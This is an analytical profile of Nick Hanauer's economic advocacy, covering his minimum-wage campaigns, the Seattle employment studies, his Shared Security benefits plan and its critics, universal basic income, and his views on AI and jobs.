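Hanauer's money played a larger part in the 2016 statewide campaign. Initiative 1433 raised Washington's minimum wage from $9.47 to $11 in 2017, $11.50 in 2018, $12 in 2019 and $13.50 in 2020, with inflation adjustments after that. It also gave workers an hour of paid sick leave for every 40 hours worked. Voters approved it with 57.4% of the vote, 1,848,583 to 1,370,907, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Minimum Wage Increase, Initiative 1433 (2016)*.

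Hanauer gave $1 million, the largest contribution to the campaign. The next three donors were an SEIU council, which gave $500,000, and two branches of the food workers' union, which gave $350,000 and $305,000 (Jenkins, 2016, *SEIU, Dr. Bronner's Behind Major Donor To Washington Minimum Wage Measure*). Together, these unions gave more than he did. Supporters raised $4.38 million in all and opponents only $84,894. With so little opposition and a margin of almost 15 points, the measure might have passed without his money, though it may have mattered earlier, when the campaign was collecting signatures.

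In a WBUR radio interview that February, *The Super-Wealthy VC Behind The Fight For A $15 Minimum Wage*, Hanauer conceded that he spent huge amounts on politics while wanting money out of it. "What does that make me? A hypocrite I guess", he said. But he distinguished donors who pay for policies that help other people from those who pay for policies that help themselves.

Hanauer faced a similar charge over his own firm's wages. When a radio host challenged him in May 2016, he admitted that the family pillow company paid about $9 an hour in North Carolina, according to MyNorthwest's *Seattle CEO pushing for $28 minimum wage, only pays $9* (2016). He answered, as he does about Walmart, that the law should raise everyone's wages together. This fits his argument, but it also shows that he was not willing to pay $15 before his rivals had to.

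### What happened to jobs and hours in Seattle

Economists watched Seattle closely because its minimum was so high. The federal minimum has never been worth more than $11.03 after inflation, according to *What Does the Seattle Experience Teach Us About Minimum Wages?* (EconoFact, 2017).

A University of Washington team published the most alarming result that June. In *Minimum Wage Increases, Wages, and Low-Wage Employment*, Jardim, Long and colleagues (2017) used the state's payroll records. Washington is one of only four states that collect hours worked as well as pay, so the team could identify low-wage jobs, defined as those paying under $19 an hour, in every industry. They compared Seattle with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other parts of Washington chosen because their low-wage employment had moved like Seattle's before the law.

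They found that the rise to $13 in 2016 increased average pay in these jobs by 3.1% but cut total hours by 9.4%. The two figures together give the change in total pay:

1.031 × 0.906 ≈ 0.934

Low-wage workers as a group were thus earning about 6.6% less than they would have without the increase, an average loss the team put at $125 a month. In a revised abstract of *Minimum-Wage Increases and Low-Wage Employment*, Jardim, Long and colleagues (2017) lowered their estimate of the fall in hours to 6–7%, which would reduce the loss of total pay to about 4%.

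The $19 cut-off is a weakness in this method. If a barista's pay rises from $18.50 to $19.50, her job drops out of the count even though she still has it. Seattle's economy was booming, with total employment up nearly 15% in two years, so many workers' pay may have risen above $19 for reasons unrelated to the law. In the published version, Jardim and colleagues accept that this part of their analysis probably overstates the losses, and they no longer find a statistically significant effect on total pay.

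The published version also gives a wide range, from −0.2 to −2.0, for the elasticity of employment, the percentage change in hours for each 1% rise in pay that the law caused. At −1, the lost hours roughly cancel the raise, so by these estimates low-wage workers' total pay could have risen or fallen.

In a follow-up study, the team avoided the cut-off problem by tracking individual workers, whatever they went on to earn. It matched people already in low-wage Seattle jobs with similar workers elsewhere in the state. The Seattle workers were just as likely as the others to stay employed. Their hours fell, most sharply in the first three months after each increase, but by late 2016 they were earning $10 to $12 more a week. Less experienced workers lost a larger share of their hours.

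But tracking people who already have jobs misses those who were never hired. After the 2016 increase, the number of people entering low-wage work in Seattle was about 10% below that of the comparison group, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study. Employers seem to have cut hours at first and then replaced fewer of the workers who left.

In 2017, the economists Michael Reich, Sylvia Allegretto and Anna Godoey at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more favourable result for food-service jobs, finding that pay rose without a measurable fall in employment. They counted everyone in the industry, including well-paid chefs and managers, and measured jobs rather than hours. Their data included the branches of chains, while the Washington team's sample over-represented single-site businesses because the team often could not tell where a chain's employees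 worked. The Berkeley team drew its comparison areas from both Washington and other states.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. When Jardim and colleagues looked at restaurant jobs at all wage levels, as the Berkeley team had, they also found an effect of about zero. They found larger losses when they counted only low-paid restaurant jobs, and still larger losses when they counted hours. If a restaurant keeps ten waiters but cuts each one's week from 30 hours to 27, total hours fall by a tenth even though the number of jobs stays the same.

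The results also depend on which areas are compared with Seattle, and neither team had an ideal comparison. Nearby employers may raise their own pay to compete with Seattle employers, which hides part of the law's effect. Distant areas may differ from Seattle in ways unrelated to wages, and few places were growing as quickly.

Later evidence on young workers fits the same pattern. In a draft brief from August 2025, WMLAD, a project that links Washington's administrative records, found that young workers' employment fell by about 2% in the quarter after the law took effect and then recovered. In most quarters they worked about half an hour less a week, with no significant change in earnings.

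### Hanauer's claims about jobs

Hanauer has always dismissed the warnings about job losses. In 2015 he called them "a scam" and said there was "absolutely no evidence anywhere" for them, GeekWire reported. That year he also pointed out that unemployment in Seattle's county had "promptly plummeted" to 3.3% after the first increase in April.

The economist David Henderson criticised this reasoning in June 2015 on the free-market website Econlib. He wrote that no economist he knew who had studied the minimum wage would consider such figures sufficient evidence. He was right, because unemployment can fall in a boom even if a wage law eliminates some jobs. One of his readers added that the rate had already been 3.7% in March, so it had not plummeted.

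Hanauer answered the general objection more fully in 2016, when he told MyNorthwest that the federal minimum had risen 22 times since 1938 without widespread job losses, except for five increases that came during recessions. This argument has the same flaw as his unemployment figures, because employment usually grows with the population. He also said that a decade of detailed studies had proved "conclusively" that raising the minimum had no effect on employment. Those studies are better evidence, and Jardim and colleagues agree that most research has found little or no effect. But most of that research examined smaller increases than Seattle's, and much of it counted jobs rather than hours.

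By October 2026 Hanauer was describing the research more carefully, writing in an online note that most studies had found "little or no job loss". He was less careful about Seattle, where he said campaigners had faced demands to prove that raising wages wouldn't eliminate jobs: "Spoiler alert: it didn't." The studies support him on people who already had low-wage jobs, who kept them and ended up earning slightly more, but not on newcomers, who found fewer openings. His statement also leaves out the lost hours.

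The Seattle studies also give little support to his larger claim that higher wages create jobs, though they are better evidence that the harm from a high minimum wage can be limited. The feedback loop he describes depends on low-paid workers having more to spend in total, but the published University of Washington study found no clear change in their total pay. The Berkeley team found no job losses in food service, but no clear job gains either.

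### The 2025 platform

In 2025 Hanauer proposed that the next Democratic presidential platform include a $25 national minimum wage, a $100,000 overtime threshold and a child credit of $500 a month.

Full-time work at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year, compared with about $15,000 at the current federal minimum. Democrats in both houses of Congress introduced $25 bills in 2026. Common Dreams reported that the House version would require large employers to pay $25 by 2031 and give smaller employers more time. Alex Jacquez, a former aide to Bernie Sanders, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that such a figure is also "an organizing tool" that gives candidates something big to run on.

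The Seattle research is a poor guide to the effects of a $25 minimum wage. It covers increases up to $13 in 2016, worth about $18 in 2026, in one of the country's richest cities. A $25 minimum would be higher than Seattle's is now, and more than half of workers in Mississippi earned less than that in 2024. Hanauer used to stress such regional differences. In the Inlander's *Q&A with Seattle venture capitalist, minimum-wage activist and one-percenter Nick Hanauer* (2014), he said that Spokane, a cheaper city in eastern Washington, should raise its minimum wage, but not to $15. Two years later he told WBUR it was "ludicrous" to expect the same minimum in New York and small-town Mississippi. A national law would be harder to avoid than Seattle's, though, because employers could not escape it by moving work outside the city.

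The overtime threshold is the salary below which a US employer must generally pay a salaried worker extra for hours above 40 a week. In 2025 the federal threshold was $35,568. A decade earlier, Hanauer had complained that full-time employees worked 47 hours a week on average and that fewer than 10% of salaried workers were entitled to overtime. Under his plan, a manager paid $60,000 for a 40-hour week would earn time and a half for extra hours, or about $300 more for a 47-hour week. Her employer could avoid the cost by sending her home on time and hiring someone else for the remaining hours, or by offering new managers a lower salary.

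The child credit would be worth $6,000 a year per child, compared with a maximum of $2,200 under the federal child tax credit in 2025. If all of the roughly 73 million U.S. children qualified, it would cost about $440 billion a year before any saving from replacing the existing credit. Taxpayers would pay for it, so unlike a higher minimum wage, it would not make low-paid workers more expensive to hire.

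## Civic Ventures, Pitchfork Economics and proposals for insecure and automated work

### Civic Ventures

Hanauer develops and promotes his proposals through Civic Ventures, the Seattle policy group he founded in 2015. In the first episode of Pitchfork Economics, the group's podcast, he called it "a group of political troublemakers devoted to positive social change". He listed the $15 minimum wage, gun violence and homelessness among its issues, and said it liked hard problems that other people did not want to work on.

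The group is small. The closing credits of a 2019 episode of Pitchfork Economics name nine people, including Hanauer. Jessyn Farrell had been a state legislator, David Goldstein (known as Goldy) a political blogger, and Paul Constant a books editor at a Seattle newspaper. Hanauer pays for the group's work. Goldstein joked on the podcast that he had thought Hanauer was a rich man who believed he knew everything, but put up with him because Hanauer was going to pay him. The staff can spend years on an unfashionable idea because they have no outside donors to satisfy, but this also leaves nobody except Hanauer to tell them when an idea is bad.

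Their work on overtime pay shows how they push an idea. Hanauer called for a higher overtime threshold in essays and worked on a federal rule with Heidi Shierholz, then chief economist at the US Labor Department, whom he later interviewed on the podcast. The department's 2016 rule would have doubled the threshold, from $23,660 to $47,476. A federal judge in Texas blocked it that November, and Trump's Labor Department later chose the lower threshold that applied in 2025. Hanauer told listeners that the Obama administration had acted too late and that the Trump administration then killed the rule, but the judge had blocked it before Trump took office. Washington State adopted its own rule in 2019, which ties the threshold to the state minimum wage and brought it to about $80,000 in 2026. Hanauer has also paid for ballot measures, such as Initiative 1433, where voters can make law directly.

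Hanauer's work on education and gun control began before Civic Ventures. He co-founded the League of Education Voters, which campaigns for Washington's schools, and gave more than $1 million to a ballot measure that allowed charter schools in the state. In a 2019 essay for *The Atlantic*, he admitted he had been wrong to expect better schools to cure inequality, and argued that low pay was the underlying problem and poor school results were largely a symptom of it. He also helped found and fund the Alliance for Gun Responsibility. Its 2014 initiative, which passed with 59% of the vote, extended background checks to private gun sales.

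### Pitchfork Economics and *Corporate Bullsh\*t*

Pitchfork Economics began in late 2018 and takes its name from Hanauer's 2014 essay. In the first episode he traced his interest in inequality to about 2007, when he saw tax tables showing how Americans' shares of income had changed. He also said that Donald Trump's election in 2016 had borne out the essay's warning of a revolt. That stretches the warning, since electing a president, even in anger, is much more ordinary than a revolt.

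Hanauer presents the weekly show with Goldstein or Constant. They introduce a subject, interview one or two guests and then discuss what they heard. They usually end an interview by asking the guest, "Why do you do this work?" Most guests are economists, other academics or Democratic politicians, and most share Hanauer's dislike of trickle-down economics.

Some guests disagree with Hanauer. In the first episode, the historian Walter Scheidel described a pattern in which only catastrophes greatly reduce inequality, which Hanauer and Beinhocker later presented at Oxford. Asked whether the United States could reduce inequality by political means, Scheidel answered "probably not". In 2026 Hanauer argued that capitalism is broken in an hour-long debate with the Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to Obama. In *Profit, Power, and the Crisis of the Common Good*, a September 2026 episode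 of Pitchfork Economics with Senator Chris Murphy, Goldstein criticized Hanauer for putting too much faith in fixing the economy as a way to fix everything else. Hanauer conceded that economics was "not everything".

Hanauer wrote *Corporate Bullsh\*t* (2023) with Donald Cohen, who runs a research group on public services, and the journalist Joan Walsh. The book collects arguments that businesses have used against regulation since the nineteenth century and sorts them into six types, from denying that a problem exists to claiming that a law will kill jobs or bring in socialism. In 1938, for example, the National Association of Manufacturers called the law that created the federal minimum wage a step towards communism and fascism. The collection is good evidence that business lobbies repeat themselves and that many of their predictions failed. But a lobby that has often been wrong can still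 be right about a particular law, so each warning has to be examined separately. In Seattle, for example, the warnings about lost hours proved partly right.

### The Shared Security System

Hanauer made his most detailed proposal for insecure work in the summer of 2015, in *Shared Security, Shared Growth*, written with Rolf. They argued that American benefits such as paid leave and pensions depend on having one full-time employer, which fewer and fewer workers have. They illustrated this with an invented worker, Zoe, who is in her late twenties and lives near Denver. The hotel where she works never gives her more than 29 hours a week, just below the 30 at which she would qualify for health insurance. She also earns about $100 a week from gardening and $150 from driving for Uber, and takes office temp jobs when she can. None of this work gives her a paid day off.

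Under their plan, every worker would have a Shared Security Account, and whoever paid the worker would have to pay into it. The benefits would be:

- prorated, so that a 20-hour week earns half the benefits of a 40-hour week
- portable, so that they follow the worker from job to job
- universal, so that contractors and app drivers earn them as employees do.

Proration would remove the hotel's reason for stopping at 29 hours. An employer who owes three-quarters of the benefits for three-quarters of the hours saves nothing by splitting one full-time job into two part-time ones.

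Hanauer and Rolf divide the benefits into two groups. Accrued benefits would build up as money in the worker's own account. They include five days of sick leave and 15 days of holiday a year, matching retirement contributions and a contribution to health insurance. Unemployment pay, compensation for injuries at work, and family and medical leave would instead come from a pooled insurance fund. Workers and employers would both pay small premiums into it, and only people who needed the money would draw on it. The distinction makes sense because everyone takes holidays, but few people could save enough on their own for a long illness.

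The contribution for leave is easy to calculate. A full-time year has 260 working days, of which 20 would be paid days off:

20 ÷ 260 = 7.69%

Uber would therefore add 7.69% to whatever Zoe earned by driving:

$150 × 0.0769 = $11.54 a week

The rate is slightly too low for a driver. An employee's 260 paid days already include her 20 days off, but Zoe earns nothing from Uber in weeks when she does not drive. If she drives for 48 weeks, she builds up about $554, but four weeks off at her usual pay would cost $600. To cover them in full, the contribution would have to be 8.33%, which is 20 days off divided by 240 days worked. Britain calculates holiday pay for workers with irregular hours by the same method, dividing time off by time worked.

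Zoe's gardening is a harder case. She found her first clients through the website TaskRabbit but now deals with them directly, so the elderly homeowners whose lawns she mows would have to make the contributions. Hanauer and Rolf accept that some people will always pay under the table. They don't settle who would hold the money, but suggest the government, a non-profit or the worker's own bank.

A set of labour standards completes the plan. Employers would have to let workers take the leave they had earned, give fair notice of their schedules and pay women and men equally. The minimum wage would rise to $15, adjusted for local living costs. The overtime threshold would rise to $69,000, which Hanauer and Rolf calculated would cover 65% of salaried workers, the same share as in 1975. Without the right to take time off, the money in Zoe's account would be of little use, because the hotel could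 dismiss her for being ill.

### Bruenig's objections

The most thorough criticism came from the left, in Matt Bruenig's *The Social Democratic Sharing Economy*. Bruenig welcomed the attempt to separate benefits from employers. But he thought Hanauer and Rolf had reinvented the European welfare state without studying it, and called their plan a first draft of systems that other countries had revised fifty times.

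Bruenig's simplest objection is that nobody can have half a health insurance policy. Hanauer and Rolf would prorate the employer's contribution rather than the cover, so a half-time worker would get half the usual contribution and have to pay the rest. California has used a similar method for app drivers since 2020. Drivers who average 25 hours a week with passengers or on the way to them qualify for a full health payment, and those who average 15 hours get half. The method is workable, but the half-time driver still faces a full-price premium. Hanauer and Rolf more or less concede this, writing that health care would ideally belong with the pooled insurance, "but that is a larger battle".

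Bruenig also objects that family benefits don't fit into an account based on earnings. A nursery place costs the same whether the parent earns $20,000 or $200,000, so a benefit that rises with pay gives the least to the parents who need it most. Hanauer and Rolf list child care, universal preschool and debt-free college as programmes separate from the account that should accompany their plan, and they include parental leave in the pooled insurance. Bruenig thinks separate systems create needless complexity and stigma, with some payments seen as earned and others as handouts. The 2015 plan had no child allowance, but Hanauer's 2025 platform includes a child credit, which is the kind of flat payment Bruenig recommended.

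Bruenig mainly objects that the plan still ties security to earnings. He would pay for benefits from general taxes that fall more heavily on high incomes, and replace a larger share of low earners' wages. In his example, unemployment pay would replace 75% of the first $40,000 of earnings, 50% of the next $40,000 and 25% of anything above that. A worker who had earned $30,000 would get $22,500, and one who had earned $100,000 would get $55,000. A flat rate of 60% would give them $18,000 and $60,000.

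Hanauer and Rolf did not propose a flat 60% or any other rate for unemployment pay, so their plan could accommodate Bruenig's scale. His complaint applies more strongly to the accrued benefits, which are designed to be proportional to pay. Zoe's account would grow slowly because she earns little, and someone without work would accrue nothing. The higher minimum wage would help Zoe but not the person without work. However, Bruenig himself makes part of the political case for earned benefits when he observes that Americans respect Social Security, which workers contribute to, and look down on other payments.

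No American law has adopted the Shared Security System as a whole. A portable-benefits bill that Farrell sponsored in Washington State's legislature in 2017 failed, as did a bill in Congress that year to spend $20 million on trials. Philadelphia came closer in 2019, when it gave nannies, cleaners and other domestic workers paid leave that builds up across employers. Washington State has introduced several parts of the system separately, including pooled insurance for family and medical leave. Initiative 1433 gives a full-time worker there about six and a half days of sick leave a year, more than the five that Hanauer and Rolf asked for. But workers can't take that leave with them to a new employer, and portable benefits were the main idea of the plan.

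### Robots and basic income

In October 2015 Hanauer offered the Shared Security System as one possible response to automation. He was speaking in Washington, D.C., with Scott Santens, who campaigns for universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. According to Brookings' transcript, *How Robotics Will Affect the Availability of Employment and Social Benefits* (2015), Hanauer called technological innovation "unambiguously good". He said that people once dug holes with their fingernails and that one machine operator can now dig as many holes as thousands of those people could, yet more people than ever dig holes for a living. He expected new kinds of jobs that nobody could foresee, and said that forty years earlier no government forecaster would have predicted 50,000 yoga studios.

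He also argued that robots cannot take all the jobs because "the robots do not eat", so nobody would be left to buy the burgers they made. This shows that mass unemployment would be bad for business as a whole, but not that it can't happen. A burger chain that automates saves on wages and loses few sales, because most of the workers it lays off bought their burgers elsewhere.

Santens asked what would become of truck drivers. Hanauer suggested that tens of thousands of former drivers might one day make a living on YouTube, and Santens replied that only a few people can. Hanauer's remarks later in the discussion support Santens's point. He said it would be a mistake to build an economy in which everybody had to be an entrepreneur, since most people want stability and security. Few jobs offer less of either than making videos for advertising money. Hanauer agreed that displaced workers would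 need help and called for "civic innovation" to keep pace with technology, giving Social Security as a past example.

Hanauer was "incredibly intrigued" by universal basic income (UBI). Santens had argued that people with a guaranteed income could refuse bad jobs, which would force employers to offer better ones. Hanauer thought this might shift power from owners to workers. He did not expect Congress to pass UBI, but wanted a state or city to try it, as Seattle had tried the $15 minimum wage.

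By 2026 he had changed his mind about universal basic income (UBI). "I think UBI is dumb", he said on Pitchfork Economics after an interview with the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards. He argued that it solves a problem that need not exist. He said that requiring large companies by law to pay workers enough to live without food stamps would remove 90% of the challenge in the economy and probably double the rate of growth. He added that technology executives like UBI because they would not have to pay for it.

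He gave no evidence for either figure, and the claim about growth is very hard to believe. The US economy has grown by a little over 2% a year this century, and nothing in the research on minimum wages suggests that higher pay could double that. He also didn't mention the trials of guaranteed income that researchers and cities had run since 2015, although he had asked for such trials. In one of the largest, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. This result doesn't refute the case for UBI or show that it transforms people's working lives.

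Higher wages also do nothing for people without jobs, the group UBI's supporters worry about most. Hanauer's answer is a federal jobs guarantee, which he called "a fantastic idea" with better economics than UBI. He liked the idea of the federal government paying the workers and towns and cities assigning the work, because local governments know what needs doing. Edwards had suggested public jobs to him as one option for the long-term unemployed, but did not want to promise one to everybody.

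### AI and jobs

Hanauer's view of automation has changed much less than his view of UBI. In the 2019 episode of Pitchfork Economics, he said that technology has always been how societies improve people's lives, and that people should instead fear neoliberalism, which concentrates the winnings and spreads the losses. He argued that workers who lost good factory jobs could often find other work, but that a job paying $7.25 an hour without health cover did not really replace one paying $30 with it.

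He gave the economist Daron Acemoglu, a guest on that episode, an example of how power decides who benefits. Suppose a company uses a machine to replace 10% of its workforce. The owners can keep the savings, or everyone who still works there can have a 10% raise. Hanauer said the second choice would set off his loop of spending and hiring. But he left out the people who lost their jobs. If 100 workers become 90 and each earns 10% more, the company's total pay is:

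90 × 1.10 = 99

That is 1% less than before. Sharing the gains prevents a large fall in workers' spending, which is a good reason to share them, but it does not create the extra demand he described. Acemoglu agreed that workers' power mattered, but objected that raising wages alone would only lead employers to automate faster. He also wanted changes in how governments support research and how companies treat their workers.

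Hanauer returned to the subject in late 2024 in an interview with David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Pitchfork Economics repeated the interview in February 2026 as *AI Won’t Decide the Future of Work*. Autor argues that AI could help to rebuild the middle class by letting people with some training do work now reserved for the most highly trained. A nurse, for example, might take on more of a doctor's tasks. Hanauer agreed that this was possible, but after Autor had left he told Goldstein, "I just think it's not probable".

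His reason was that higher productivity has often failed to raise pay. An office assistant with a computer does perhaps ten times the work of one with a typewriter, he said, and earns less. Autor replied that many people can do such jobs, so employers need not pay much. Hanauer countered that some McDonald's workers earn $20 an hour and others $7.25 for the same work, so the difference must be power. His comparison is strong because the skill is identical and the law accounts for much of the gap, but it covers a single job, and Autor was explaining why some jobs pay more than others. Autor pointed out that occupations rank in much the same order of pay in almost every country, while the size of the gaps varies enormously. Scarcity of workers could explain most of the ranking, and power could still explain much of the size of the gaps.

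In the 2026 episode with Edwards, Constant asked Hanauer whether he knew anyone who had lost a job to AI. Hanauer did not think so, and admitted that the people he socialises with are not the ones likely to be affected. Constant, a writer, knew at least a dozen. Hanauer said that AI tools made his own staff more productive, and that he wanted them to do more and better work rather than to employ fewer people. He suspected that many companies would do the same, since firms can compete on quality as well as price. Constant replied that many choose price. Hanauer's approach to his own staff is a poor guide to what other employers will do, because he runs Civic Ventures to win arguments and has no shareholders asking him to cut costs.

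Hanauer's most recent essay on the AI industry, published on 3 December 2026, is about its leaders rather than its effect on jobs. In it he criticised the return of Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. By his account, Huang resigned in November over his personal conduct, the stock market fell, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Hanauer contrasted him with James Burke of Johnson & Johnson, who in 1982 recalled about 31 million bottles of the painkiller Tylenol, at a cost of about $100 million, after someone had poisoned a few of them. Johnson & Johnson's credo put customers first and stockholders last, while Nvidia's board named them in the opposite order when it explained Huang's return.

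One admirable executive is little evidence of how executives generally behaved in 1982, and Hanauer himself mentions the tobacco bosses of the time. His argument about executive pay is stronger. He says it was once about 30 times that of a company's average worker. But Huang is an odd example, because his ratio of 166 is well below the average of about 280 that the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, reported for large American companies in 2024.
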